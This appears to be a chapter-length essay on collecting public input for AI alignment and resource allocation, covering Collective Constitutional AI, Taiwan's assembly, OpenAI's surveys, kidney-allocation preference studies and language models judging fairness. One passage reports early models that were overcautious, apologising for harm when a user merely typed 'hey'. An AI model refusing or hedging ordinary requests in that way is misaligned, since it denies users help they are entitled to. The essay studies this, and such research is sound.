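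A developer could directly test how real consequences and personal cost affect ratings by paying three groups of raters the same fee to compare the same answers about dividing a charity's budget. The first group would rate as usual. The second would know that the charity would carry out one of the group's choices, drawn at random. The third would be told the same, and would also pay part of the cost of that choice from money it could otherwise keep. Each rater would see some pairs twice, in a different order, so that the developer could measure consistency. If the second and third groups were more consistent than the first but preferred the same answers on average, developers could make up for noise in cost-free ratings by collecting more of them. If those groups preferred different answers, collecting more cost-free ratings would only make the developer more certain of what the first group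 preferred.

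## Public constitutions and alignment assemblies: what participants were asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Unlike RLHF raters, who judge particular answers, the participants judged general rules, such as that an AI should be kind. They saw no examples of how a chatbot following these rules would behave.

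This vote was the basis for Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues published the data and a long list of their own judgment calls, so readers can trace how a participant's remark about AI became an instruction for training a model.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

People took part through Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could write a new one. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could join, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions.

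The 1,002 participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes divided by the number of statements.) The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible suggestions, leaving 275 statements. The average participant therefore voted on at most about one in seven of them.

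One of the rejected statements was that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Many people would find that unfair, but it at least addressed who should have access to AI. Huang and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with their decisions about what to remove.

The researchers then used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B. They scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

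$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s).$$

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it. If everyone in group A supports it but only 40% of group B does, it scores 0.40, however small group B is. Multiplying the groups' support rates therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one.

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72% agreement in both groups, and 72% in one group was enough only if the other was unanimous. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's own constitution for its Claude models, since they knew that training worked with a document of roughly that length. The cut-off therefore reflects a target length rather than a judgment about where consensus begins. Participants were not asked how to allocate the limited space.

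In the clinic example, all three principles would have passed this test if 90% of each group had agreed with them, even though the clinic doesn't have enough staff to follow all three.

Next, the researchers merged statements that expressed similar ideas, reducing ten statements about objectivity and bias, for example, to four. They didn't want an idea to count for more just because several people had submitted it, which is reasonable, since participants hadn't seen everything that others had written. But they concede that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The number of people who volunteer an idea is also one of the few hints in such data about how much it matters to them.

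Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between two chatbot responses, which gave 75 principles.

### Three principles and one caseworker

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists all 75 principles. They include preferring the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", preferring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and supporting "universal human equality and treating everyone equally well".

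Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to share out six hours of a caseworker's time among twelve people who need help with a form. An equal split gives each person half an hour. One of the twelve is deafblind and needs two hours with an interpreter to complete it. The disability principle supports giving her the two hours, which leaves the others about 22 minutes each. The helpfulness principle supports giving whoever is talking to the system as much time as they want. The equality principle could support either equal time or an equal chance of finishing the form.

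The statements behind all three principles passed the cut-off, but we can't tell from this which principle should give way when they conflict, or by how much. As with the clinic's votes, more precise percentages wouldn't show how many minutes people would take from the other eleven to follow the disability principle.

A few statements did put one thing ahead of another. Four of the organisers' 21 opening statements said that the AI should:

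- prioritise the needs of marginalised communities;
- protect free speech even when the speech might be harmful;
- put the common good above individual preferences or rights;
- put individual liberty above collective welfare.

None of the four appears in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues report that the last two, which contradict each other, failed because neither had the support of both opinion groups.

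Yet similar ideas passed easily when they were stated without a trade-off. The constitution favours responses that encourage "the common good between humans" and respect "human autonomy". Selecting statements for broad agreement tends to keep ones like these and drop those that say who or what should lose out. Dropping the two contested statements was probably right, since a developer shouldn't claim that the public puts the collective first when the public is divided. But a model trained on the constitution still has to respond somehow when the two values conflict, and readers of the 75 principles wouldn't learn that people disagreed about what it should do.

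### Who settled the conflicts

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles "up to the model" and weighted every principle equally, although some probably matter more to people than others. During training, an AI model compares responses using a given principle, and the procedure does not specify what to do when another principle favors a different response.

The researchers still had to make one trade-off. Their first models were, in their word, "annoying". A user who typed "hey" might get an apology for earlier inappropriate and harmful responses. The training data contained so many examples about avoiding harm that the models had become less helpful. The researchers fixed this by giving those examples less weight, using human evaluations as a guide. The fix was sensible, but it meant that the developers themselves decided, after the vote, how much harm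 avoidance to give up for helpfulness.

The researchers then compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same. The two scored almost the same on general knowledge questions (72.3% against 72.4% correct) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

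Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the Anthropic-constitution model led by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper describes this gap as only just statistically significant, while the researchers' earlier blog post reported no significant differences. The paper also labels the score "harmlessness" in its text but "harmfulness" in its results table, so it's best not to rely on the figure.

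The public model's answers to opinion polls were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. Many participants wanted an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their wishes would match their political opinions less closely.

None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Some of the public's principles may have had little chance to affect the model, because the researchers reused training prompts that might not have raised the relevant issues. They call this "likely a mistake". A hospital that trained a system on public principles about scarcity would need training prompts that involve scarce resources.

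### The organisers' case

The organisers could reply that a benefits office is an unfair test, because they wanted rules of conduct for a chatbot, and a chatbot can be courteous to one user without being less courteous to another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate. It calls the project a success and values the process more than the resulting model. For a chatbot's rules of conduct, it makes sense to look for rules that both opinion groups accept, since people who disagree about taxes can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't bully them.

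Some of the principles would help an allocator. One is that the model should avoid discriminating "on race or sexual preference", which rules out certain reasons for putting one patient ahead of another. Broad agreement is a good basis for such a ban, which works even if no one knows how strongly people feel about it. But after excluding those reasons, a system still has to choose among patients who differ in urgency, expected benefit and waiting time.

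Huang and colleagues also recommend letting participants talk to each other instead of only voting, and asking them to judge particular cases. Both changes would make trade-offs easier to see. In a discussion, for example, someone can point out a drawback that a statement leaves out.

### An assembly in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of alignment assemblies in May 2023. In March 2024 it held an online assembly on how large internet platforms should use AI to deal with misinformation, and reported the results in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages at random to recruit participants, and 447 people attended. They received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in groups of about ten and put questions to experts.

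*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, presents the first topic as a choice ("Which is preferable") between stronger self-regulation by the platforms and stronger supervision by the government. On the questionnaire, however, participants rated each proposal separately from 0 to 10, before and after the discussion, so they didn't have to choose between them. The ministry counted a rating of 6 or more as agreement.

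| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose large fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should have offending AI systems suspended until reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
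| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

After the discussion, 85.3% wanted the platforms to bear primary responsibility and 86.2% wanted the government to bear it, so at least 71.5% agreed with both. Perhaps they took "primary" to mean "serious". This ambiguity is manageable for a government, which can regulate platforms and also expect them to regulate themselves. But if a transplant service asked about two patients in the same way, it could find that most people thought each of them should have first claim on the same kidney.

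The discussion in Taiwan did change minds about disclosing algorithms, where agreement fell by 27.5 percentage points. Support for education spending fell slightly less when Busemeyer's interviewers mentioned higher taxes, whereas nobody in Taiwan had added a cost to the question. This is probably the best evidence from these exercises for the organisers' claim that discussion can reveal what a vote does not show.

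It isn't proof, though, because the ministry doesn't explain the fall. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help people who spread misinformation avoid detection, or stopped believing anyone would read the algorithms. The ministry also compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so it can't separate the effect of talking from that of reading the handbook or hearing the experts. Agreement with the other four proposals fell by no more than 7 points.

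A vote on a bundle of policies is more informative than separate ratings of each policy, because people have to accept or reject the whole bundle, including any parts they dislike. Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, describes an alignment assembly that ended with such a vote. More than 85% of its members were happy with the bundle, the rest said they could live with it, and Tang says it soon became law. To learn what people would give up, however, an organiser would have to offer at least two bundles that cost the same.

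### Opinions that change from day to day

Discussion can improve people's answers, but it raises the question of which answers to use. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams that OpenAI paid to test ways for the public to help govern AI. Many teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next. OpenAI doesn't give the size of these changes or the reasons for them. People may have learnt something, as they perhaps did in Taiwan, or they may have had no settled opinion.

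OpenAI suggests looking for the values that are harder to change and repeating the exercises often enough to notice real shifts. This is good advice for a chatbot, where a small change in tone from one month to the next does little harm. Frequent revision does more damage when people are waiting for something scarce. A patient near the top of a transplant list could drop several places overnight because a new panel had voted.

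Collective Dialogues, one of the ten teams, found in each of its sessions a small group who thought it wrong in any circumstances to restrict what AI assistants may answer. Majority voting produced results that these people strongly disagreed with. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to spread across statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt. The teams that looked for proposals with support across political divides had some success. Among participants from the United States, every Collective Dialogues guideline, including those on vaccine information, won the support of over 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans.

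### Judging cases instead of principles

In OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

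Cases are less vague than principles. Almost everybody can endorse "be respectful", but a participant ranking four responses has to put one last. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviour "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Its example is erotica, which people judged without considering children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot.

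OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against the company's safety policy, changes it already had under way, and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. For instance, writing one persuasive political message for one user may be harmless, but writing a million of them might not be. The company adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected others, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The reviewers had good reasons to look beyond individual conversations, but this meant that the company decided how to trade off the public's preferences against other concerns.

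The same survey supplied the data for *CoVal*, which Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026. Besides ranking the responses, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). A criterion might be that the answer gives evidence, or that it gives a history of the idea in question. Participants could show how much they cared about each criterion, but they could also give +10 to all of them.

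This created a small scarcity problem, because the chatbot's answers had limited room. The average prompt had 15 criteria, and an answer about universal basic income that met all of its criteria would have been too long. Other criteria contradicted each other. The researchers used a language model and human review to cut each list to about four compatible, highly rated criteria. For scores based on the full lists, they weighted each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one with the same rating from its author alone.

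Shortening the lists did little harm for chatbot answers. When Hitzig and colleagues tested the full and short versions on new answers, each matched the crowd's ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. An allocator should be more careful about shortening them. The researchers warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants, and a need that few people share, such as an interpreter for a rare language, could easily miss the top four.

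### Three choices out of seventeen

A simple way to stop people from supporting everything is to limit how many things they can choose. Anthropic (2026) limited people to three choices on some questions in its first Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over published in June 2026. The question about fears let people flag as many as they liked.

| Question | Limit | Most common answers |
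|---|---|---|
| Hopes for AI | Three out of 17 | Curing diseases (48%), helping people with disabilities (36%), technological progress and making life easier (23% each) |
| Fears about AI | None, from a list of 20 | Job loss (64%), becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56%), misinformation (52%) |
| What would best ensure that AI benefits humanity | Three | Making companies legally liable for harm (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs (29%), slowing development for safety (27%) |

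Respondents could choose up to three of the 17 hopes, so if everyone used all three choices, the percentages would add up to 300, or about 18 per hope. The 48% who chose curing diseases put it ahead of at least 14 other hopes. There was no limit on the number of fears, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" counted. Anthropic rightly warns that the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. They don't show that Americans fear losing jobs (64%) more than they hope for cures (48%).

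The limit on choices also allows a rough check on the public constitution, where participants broadly agreed on accessibility for disabled people but could do so without giving anything up. In the Public Record, where choosing one option meant leaving out another, helping people with disabilities came second out of 17. The public constitution concerns how a chatbot should behave, while the Public Record question concerns what people hope AI will achieve, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the result suggests that people's support for disabled people is more than politeness.

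A planner would still lack most of the information she needs. Only a respondent's top three hopes count, so a hope that everyone placed fourth would score 0%. Respondents also choose between hopes such as curing cancer and making websites easier to use with a screen reader as though they cost the same. The figures of 48% for cures and 36% for disability support don't show how people would divide money between the two. Those percentages could come from people who would give nearly everything to cures, or from people who would split the money equally.

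The wording of the choices matters here too. "Safety over growth" got 44%, while slowing AI development for the sake of safety got 27%. The second describes more plainly what people would have to accept. But people could pick only three options, and some who picked the first may have felt that it covered the second, so the gap doesn't measure how many changed their minds when the trade-off was made plainer.

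Anthropic reports that where Americans disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they held their views. That is reassuring for a company writing general policy, but differences in intensity matter to an allocator. The two towns in the clinic example also differed only in intensity, and they needed different plans.

Neither *CoVal* nor the Public Record asked anyone to divide a fixed resource. Engaged California's question about jobs and retraining comes closer, but it leaves out how much of either the state could afford. A survey like the Public Record could give each respondent an imaginary £100 million to divide among the 17 hopes. Anyone who wanted another £10 million for cures would then have to decide which other hopes to take it from.

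## Allocation studies: choices between patients and other claimants

Researchers have collected thousands of choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, each of which means turning the other patient down, as a possible guide for allocation systems. The patients are invented and the respondents lose nothing, so the studies are a good test of whether showing people the trade-off is enough.

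### From survey answers to a kidney algorithm

Some people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs trade, so each donor gives a kidney to the patient in another pair. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the trades. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked out how public judgments could help such an algorithm choose between patients when it can't match everyone.

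Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with blood type B each have a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the other pairs but not with both. Either trade produces two transplants, so an algorithm that only counts transplants provides no basis for choosing between the two type B patients.

Freedman and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which patient characteristics a kidney policy "morally ought" and ought not to take into account. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had given it as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related habits such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three characteristics and gave each two values, which made eight patient profiles.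 Another 289 workers then imagined having one kidney to allocate and chose a recipient from each of the 28 possible pairs of profiles.

The researchers turned the choices into scores using a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which profile $i$ beats profile $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$.

| Patient | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
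| Aged 30, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

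Nobody in the survey compared one patient with several, so these scores should not be read as the value of a transplant. Read that way, they would imply that one patient from the first row outweighs four from the second, whose scores add up to slightly less than 1. The scores also depend partly on the formula. Their square roots would fit the same choices equally well if the formula squared them again, and one patient from the first row would then outweigh two from the second but not three.

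Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds $Q$, the largest number of patients it can match that day. It then looks at every set of trades $M$ that matches $Q$ patients and picks the one with the highest total score:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{v \in M} w_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M| = Q,$$

where $w_v$ is the score of patient $v$'s profile. A high-scoring patient can therefore displace a low-scoring one but can't reduce the number of matches made that day.

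The researchers ran 20 five-year simulations of daily matching with each algorithm. Both matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched patients from the first row of the table nearly twice as often as patients from the last. The algorithms' results differed mainly for pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, who can accept only a type O kidney.

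In another test, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993. This kept the eight profiles in the same order but almost removed the gaps between them, and the results barely changed. In principle, the gaps can affect which patients are matched. For example, one patient from the first row and one from the last have a higher combined total than two from the second row under the original scores, but a lower one under the evenly spaced weights. Such cases had little effect on the overall results.

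This is good evidence that cost-free ordinal data can be enough for some allocation tasks. A system that only breaks ties mostly needs an order of priority among patients, which the survey provided.

It doesn't follow that an exchange should adopt this order. The respondents read about kidney waiting lists, so they couldn't have known that their preferences would mainly affect hard-to-match patients in an exchange. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, tested it only in simulation, and advise against using their weights for real patients. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights. But the existing method isn't a high standard, since they report that committees at most working exchanges set weights in ways that are often opaque and ad hoc.

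### The same question on another day

Freedman and colleagues questioned each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make them harder to recognise. They meant three pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

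In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited seven and could work 30 hours. They also differ in weight and in how many elderly relatives depend on them. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analysed gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on hard ones. Only five of them never changed an answer to a repeated question. On the smaller study's hard pairs, 19 people gave their usual answer 90% to 95% of the time. The paper's abstract reports that people changed their answers to controversial questions 10% to 18% of the time, but its tables support a range of about 10% to 14% for the pairs that really divided people.

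These percentages make people look steadier than they are, because someone who answers at random still gives her "usual" answer at least half the time. If a person gives her usual answer a share $s$ of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability $2s(1-s)$. Averaged over people whose shares have mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$2\left(\bar{s} - \bar{s}^2 - \sigma^2\right).$$

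For one of the hard pairs, the mean was 0.864 and the standard deviation 0.144, so a researcher who asked that question on two different days could expect about 19% of people to change their answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. After each choice in the larger study, a window asked them to confirm who would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers.

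People changed their minds more often when their choices as a whole suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. Among the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in estimated value was 0.43. Some of that correlation arises because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the values from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. But random utility models would also predict such a correlation. A high rate of reversals may therefore indicate to an allocator that two claims are close, although it could also indicate non-attitudes.

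These results also suggest that real stakes could have only a limited effect, because these participants already seem to have been paying attention. Boerstler and colleagues say doctors or kidney patients might answer differently from people with no immediate stake in the decision, but they didn't test this.

To see how much the reversals would matter to an AI system, the researchers trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models trained on two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 73% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to few answers. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs.

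Pooling many people's answers helps, because random reversals tend to cancel out. But it can't settle a question on which people are almost evenly split. In one hard pair, participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, and a hospital that repeated the survey a week later might easily get the opposite majority. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days before basing a policy on the answers.

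### What people say while they choose

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans while they made similar choices. Each received at least $20, and more if the interview ran past 45 minutes. Their choices affected neither their pay nor any patient's treatment.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise gave a characteristic different weight at different levels. For example, a person might ignore a few drinks a week but hold ten a day strongly against a patient. Many researchers fit formulas that add a fixed amount for each extra drink, which can't represent that view. Some interviewees also ignored some characteristics to make the decision easier, or gave each patient points for favourable ones.

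Four people changed an opinion during the interview. Six were uncertain about their judgments, and some of them said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and monitor it closely.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they suggest that some problems with survey answers don't arise from the answers being cost-free. A hypothetical question could include the further information about a patient that some respondents want. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that a fuller description brought imagined choices about electric shocks closer to real ones. Surveys could also let respondents answer that they don't know, because a survey that makes them pick a patient records firm and uncertain choices in the same way.

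### People who have to live with the rule

Most participants in these studies were unfamiliar with kidney allocation. Those in *WeBuildAI*, a project that Lee and colleagues described in 2019, were instead involved in the service that its algorithm would run, which transports donated food. Keswani and colleagues report that these participants answered questions about trade-offs between equity and efficiency. For instance, sending food to the nearest charity saves driving time but may leave a poorer district with less.

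A volunteer who drives for such a service, or a charity that depends on it, has to live with the resulting rule. Their answers are therefore closer to choices with real consequences than a Mechanical Turk worker's answers about imaginary patients, though each of them still has only a small influence on a shared rule. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as how much food a charity can store. But because the rule affects them, they have a reason to favour themselves. A driver may say that efficiency matters most because he would like shorter trips. This possible bias is a reason to consult impartial deciders as well. To separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest, researchers would need to put the same questions to outsiders who have the same knowledge.

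*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that community participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It also warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes participation as instrumental in designing and building the food-transport algorithm. So the project was tied to a real service, unlike the kidney studies, although this doesn't establish how much the service came to rely on the algorithm.

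### Language models choosing between patients

A hospital could ask a language model to choose between patients instead of running a survey. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kidney questions that people had answered in three earlier studies by Freedman and colleagues, Boerstler and colleagues, and McElfresh and colleagues (*Indecision Modeling*, 2021). Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

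On 14 questions from McElfresh and colleagues, people went against the most common choice in 17.3% of their answers. Eight models, each asked 60 times, did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. Dickerson and colleagues seem to have compared each model with its own most common choice, so these figures measure how much the answers varied, not how well the models matched people. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 6.2% even though it preferred patients with fewer dependants and most people chose those with more.

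The models matched the majority of people on easy questions. They generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and they ranked the same two of Freedman and colleagues' profiles highest and the same two lowest as people did. They differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. On the hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to time on the waiting list.

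One objection is that the 17.3% comes from many different people, whereas each model is a single system answering the same question repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put every case to the same system. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the system's decisions should vary as much as people's. If 60% of people would give a kidney to patient A and 40% to patient B, a system that copied the split would give it to B in four out of ten identical cases. This would be a weighted lottery, which a hospital should adopt only if it has decided that a lottery is fair. Some of the variation among people also comes from individuals changing their minds from day to day, and there is no obvious reason to reproduce that.

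Dickerson and colleagues propose something more modest that avoids this difficulty. A system that advises doctors could show several plausible recommendations and how often people favour each. The doctors would then see that people disagree, which they could not tell from a single confident answer.

The researchers also offered a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the questions, while the models rarely did. The researchers then fine-tuned four models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The training used the first 30 of 40 choices made by each of 132 people, and the last 10 were kept for testing. Before this training, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of those choices came in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where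 the person had chosen the coin. The models had learnt to choose the coin more often, but not to identify the cases where people hesitate, which an allocator needs to do.

Without the coin option, fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%. A decision tree (a simple flowchart of yes/no questions) reached 78% with the same data, so the language model had no advantage as a predictor. Both figures are closer to the best possible accuracy than they look, because no model can predict every choice if people reverse their own answers to hard questions.

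These questions are stylised, as Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a patient in a few words and leave out medical compatibility, logistics and law. In Freedman and colleagues' data, every respondent received $1.00 whichever patients they chose, so their answers cost them nothing. We can't assume that pay was also fixed in McElfresh and colleagues' study, but the patients were invented, so nobody could have carried out the choices.

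### Language models dividing goods

Many allocation problems involve several goods that people value differently. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) asked models to divide such goods fairly and compared their answers with people's answers to a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. People often chose the division that left recipients most nearly equal. The models rarely did, unless the equal division was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have somebody else's share. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked equal divisions when they could choose from a list instead of devising their own, and the form of a question also affects people's answers in surveys.

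An example from the paper shows that an equal division can leave everyone worse off than an unequal one. One person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the third item to the first person and the first item to the second leaves both with exactly 35, but nobody gets the remaining item. Giving the first item to the first person and the other two to the second leaves them with 45 and 65. In some of the questionnaire's problems, people did leave an item unused to keep a division free of envy. They lost nothing by doing so, because only the imaginary recipients went without. A clinic that left staff hours unused for the same reason would have to explain this to patients.

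*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in the position of a recipient. The human answers came from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the participant, who received a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. This $73 share counts as proportional because it is 31% of the total, more than a quarter, but the participant might still prefer another pirate's share.

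Hosseini and colleagues paid every participant a flat $1.00, "independent of their choices", and nobody received any treasure. They asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time, but kept it only 31% of the time when they could swap. An allocation system that aimed to satisfy recipients would therefore look successful or unsuccessful depending on which of these two cost-free questions the recipients were asked.

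Models set a stricter standard than people. When participants could see everyone's share and decide whether their own was acceptable, they accepted 86% of a set of shares that were proportional or slightly below proportional. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. Han and colleagues point out that a stricter standard isn't necessarily safer. A perfectly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so a model that accepts only such a division may reject arrangements that the people it represents would accept.

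Han and colleagues also compared the swaps people and models made when they knew how much the other pirates valued each share. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models took it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did. Han and colleagues read this as consistent with concern for others. It may be, but participants gave up only imaginary treasure. People also passed up many swaps that would have helped everyone, including themselves, so some of the apparently selfless swaps may be mistakes. Paying participants in proportion to their final share would have given them a reason to check the numbers and made selfless swaps cost them money.

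Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the human answers. Phi-4-14B became more accurate on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but mostly because it gave the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B became more than 40% less accurate on questions about swapping. The researchers conclude that the available human data are too limited to teach models how people judge fairness, and they don't take the result as evidence against fine-tuning in general.

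The way researchers score accuracy may also encourage this kind of copying. Suppose that 70% of people call a share acceptable. A model that always says "yes" will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time represents the group better, but it will match only

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of the time. In addition, Han and colleagues took each model's single most likely answer wherever the software allowed it. Under that setting, even a model that had learnt the 70–30 split exactly would say "yes" every time.

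They recommend reporting accuracy separately for questions on which people agree and those on which they disagree, and using training data that preserve the disagreement. For Boerstler and colleagues' closest pair, a developer would then record that people chose the first patient 53% of the time and the second 47%, instead of marking the first patient as the right answer.

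## Trials of elicitation with budgets, prices and limited votes

Data can show that people disagreed about which of two kidney patients to choose without showing how much the choice mattered to each person. Researchers have tried to measure this by making respondents give something up within a survey. Respondents name a price, spend a limited number of voting credits, divide a budget, or choose between whole packages.

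The money and credits are usually imaginary. A participant who spends most of her credits on one policy has fewer left for the others, but leftover credits are worth nothing to her afterwards, and she doesn't have to pay the price she named.

### Naming a price for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, also tested the alternative they recommend. They built CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 judgments about chatbot answers. A labeller saw two answers to the same prompt, chose the better one, and entered the most she would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other.

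Five people did all the labelling. They reported that naming a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better answer, which is little extra time for the information gained. Only one person judged each item in the training data. On a separate set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. If agreement means picking the same answer, they would have agreed half the time by guessing.

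The labellers almost certainly didn't have a limited budget, though the paper doesn't make this obvious. One caption describes the prices as coming "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts". But a footnote calls the method "simple stated WTP" (willingness to pay), the labelling instructions mention no budget, and the conclusion lists a fixed budget as an idea for future work. A labeller could price every improvement at $6 and never run out of money, so she had to judge how much each improvement was worth but not which ones to go without.

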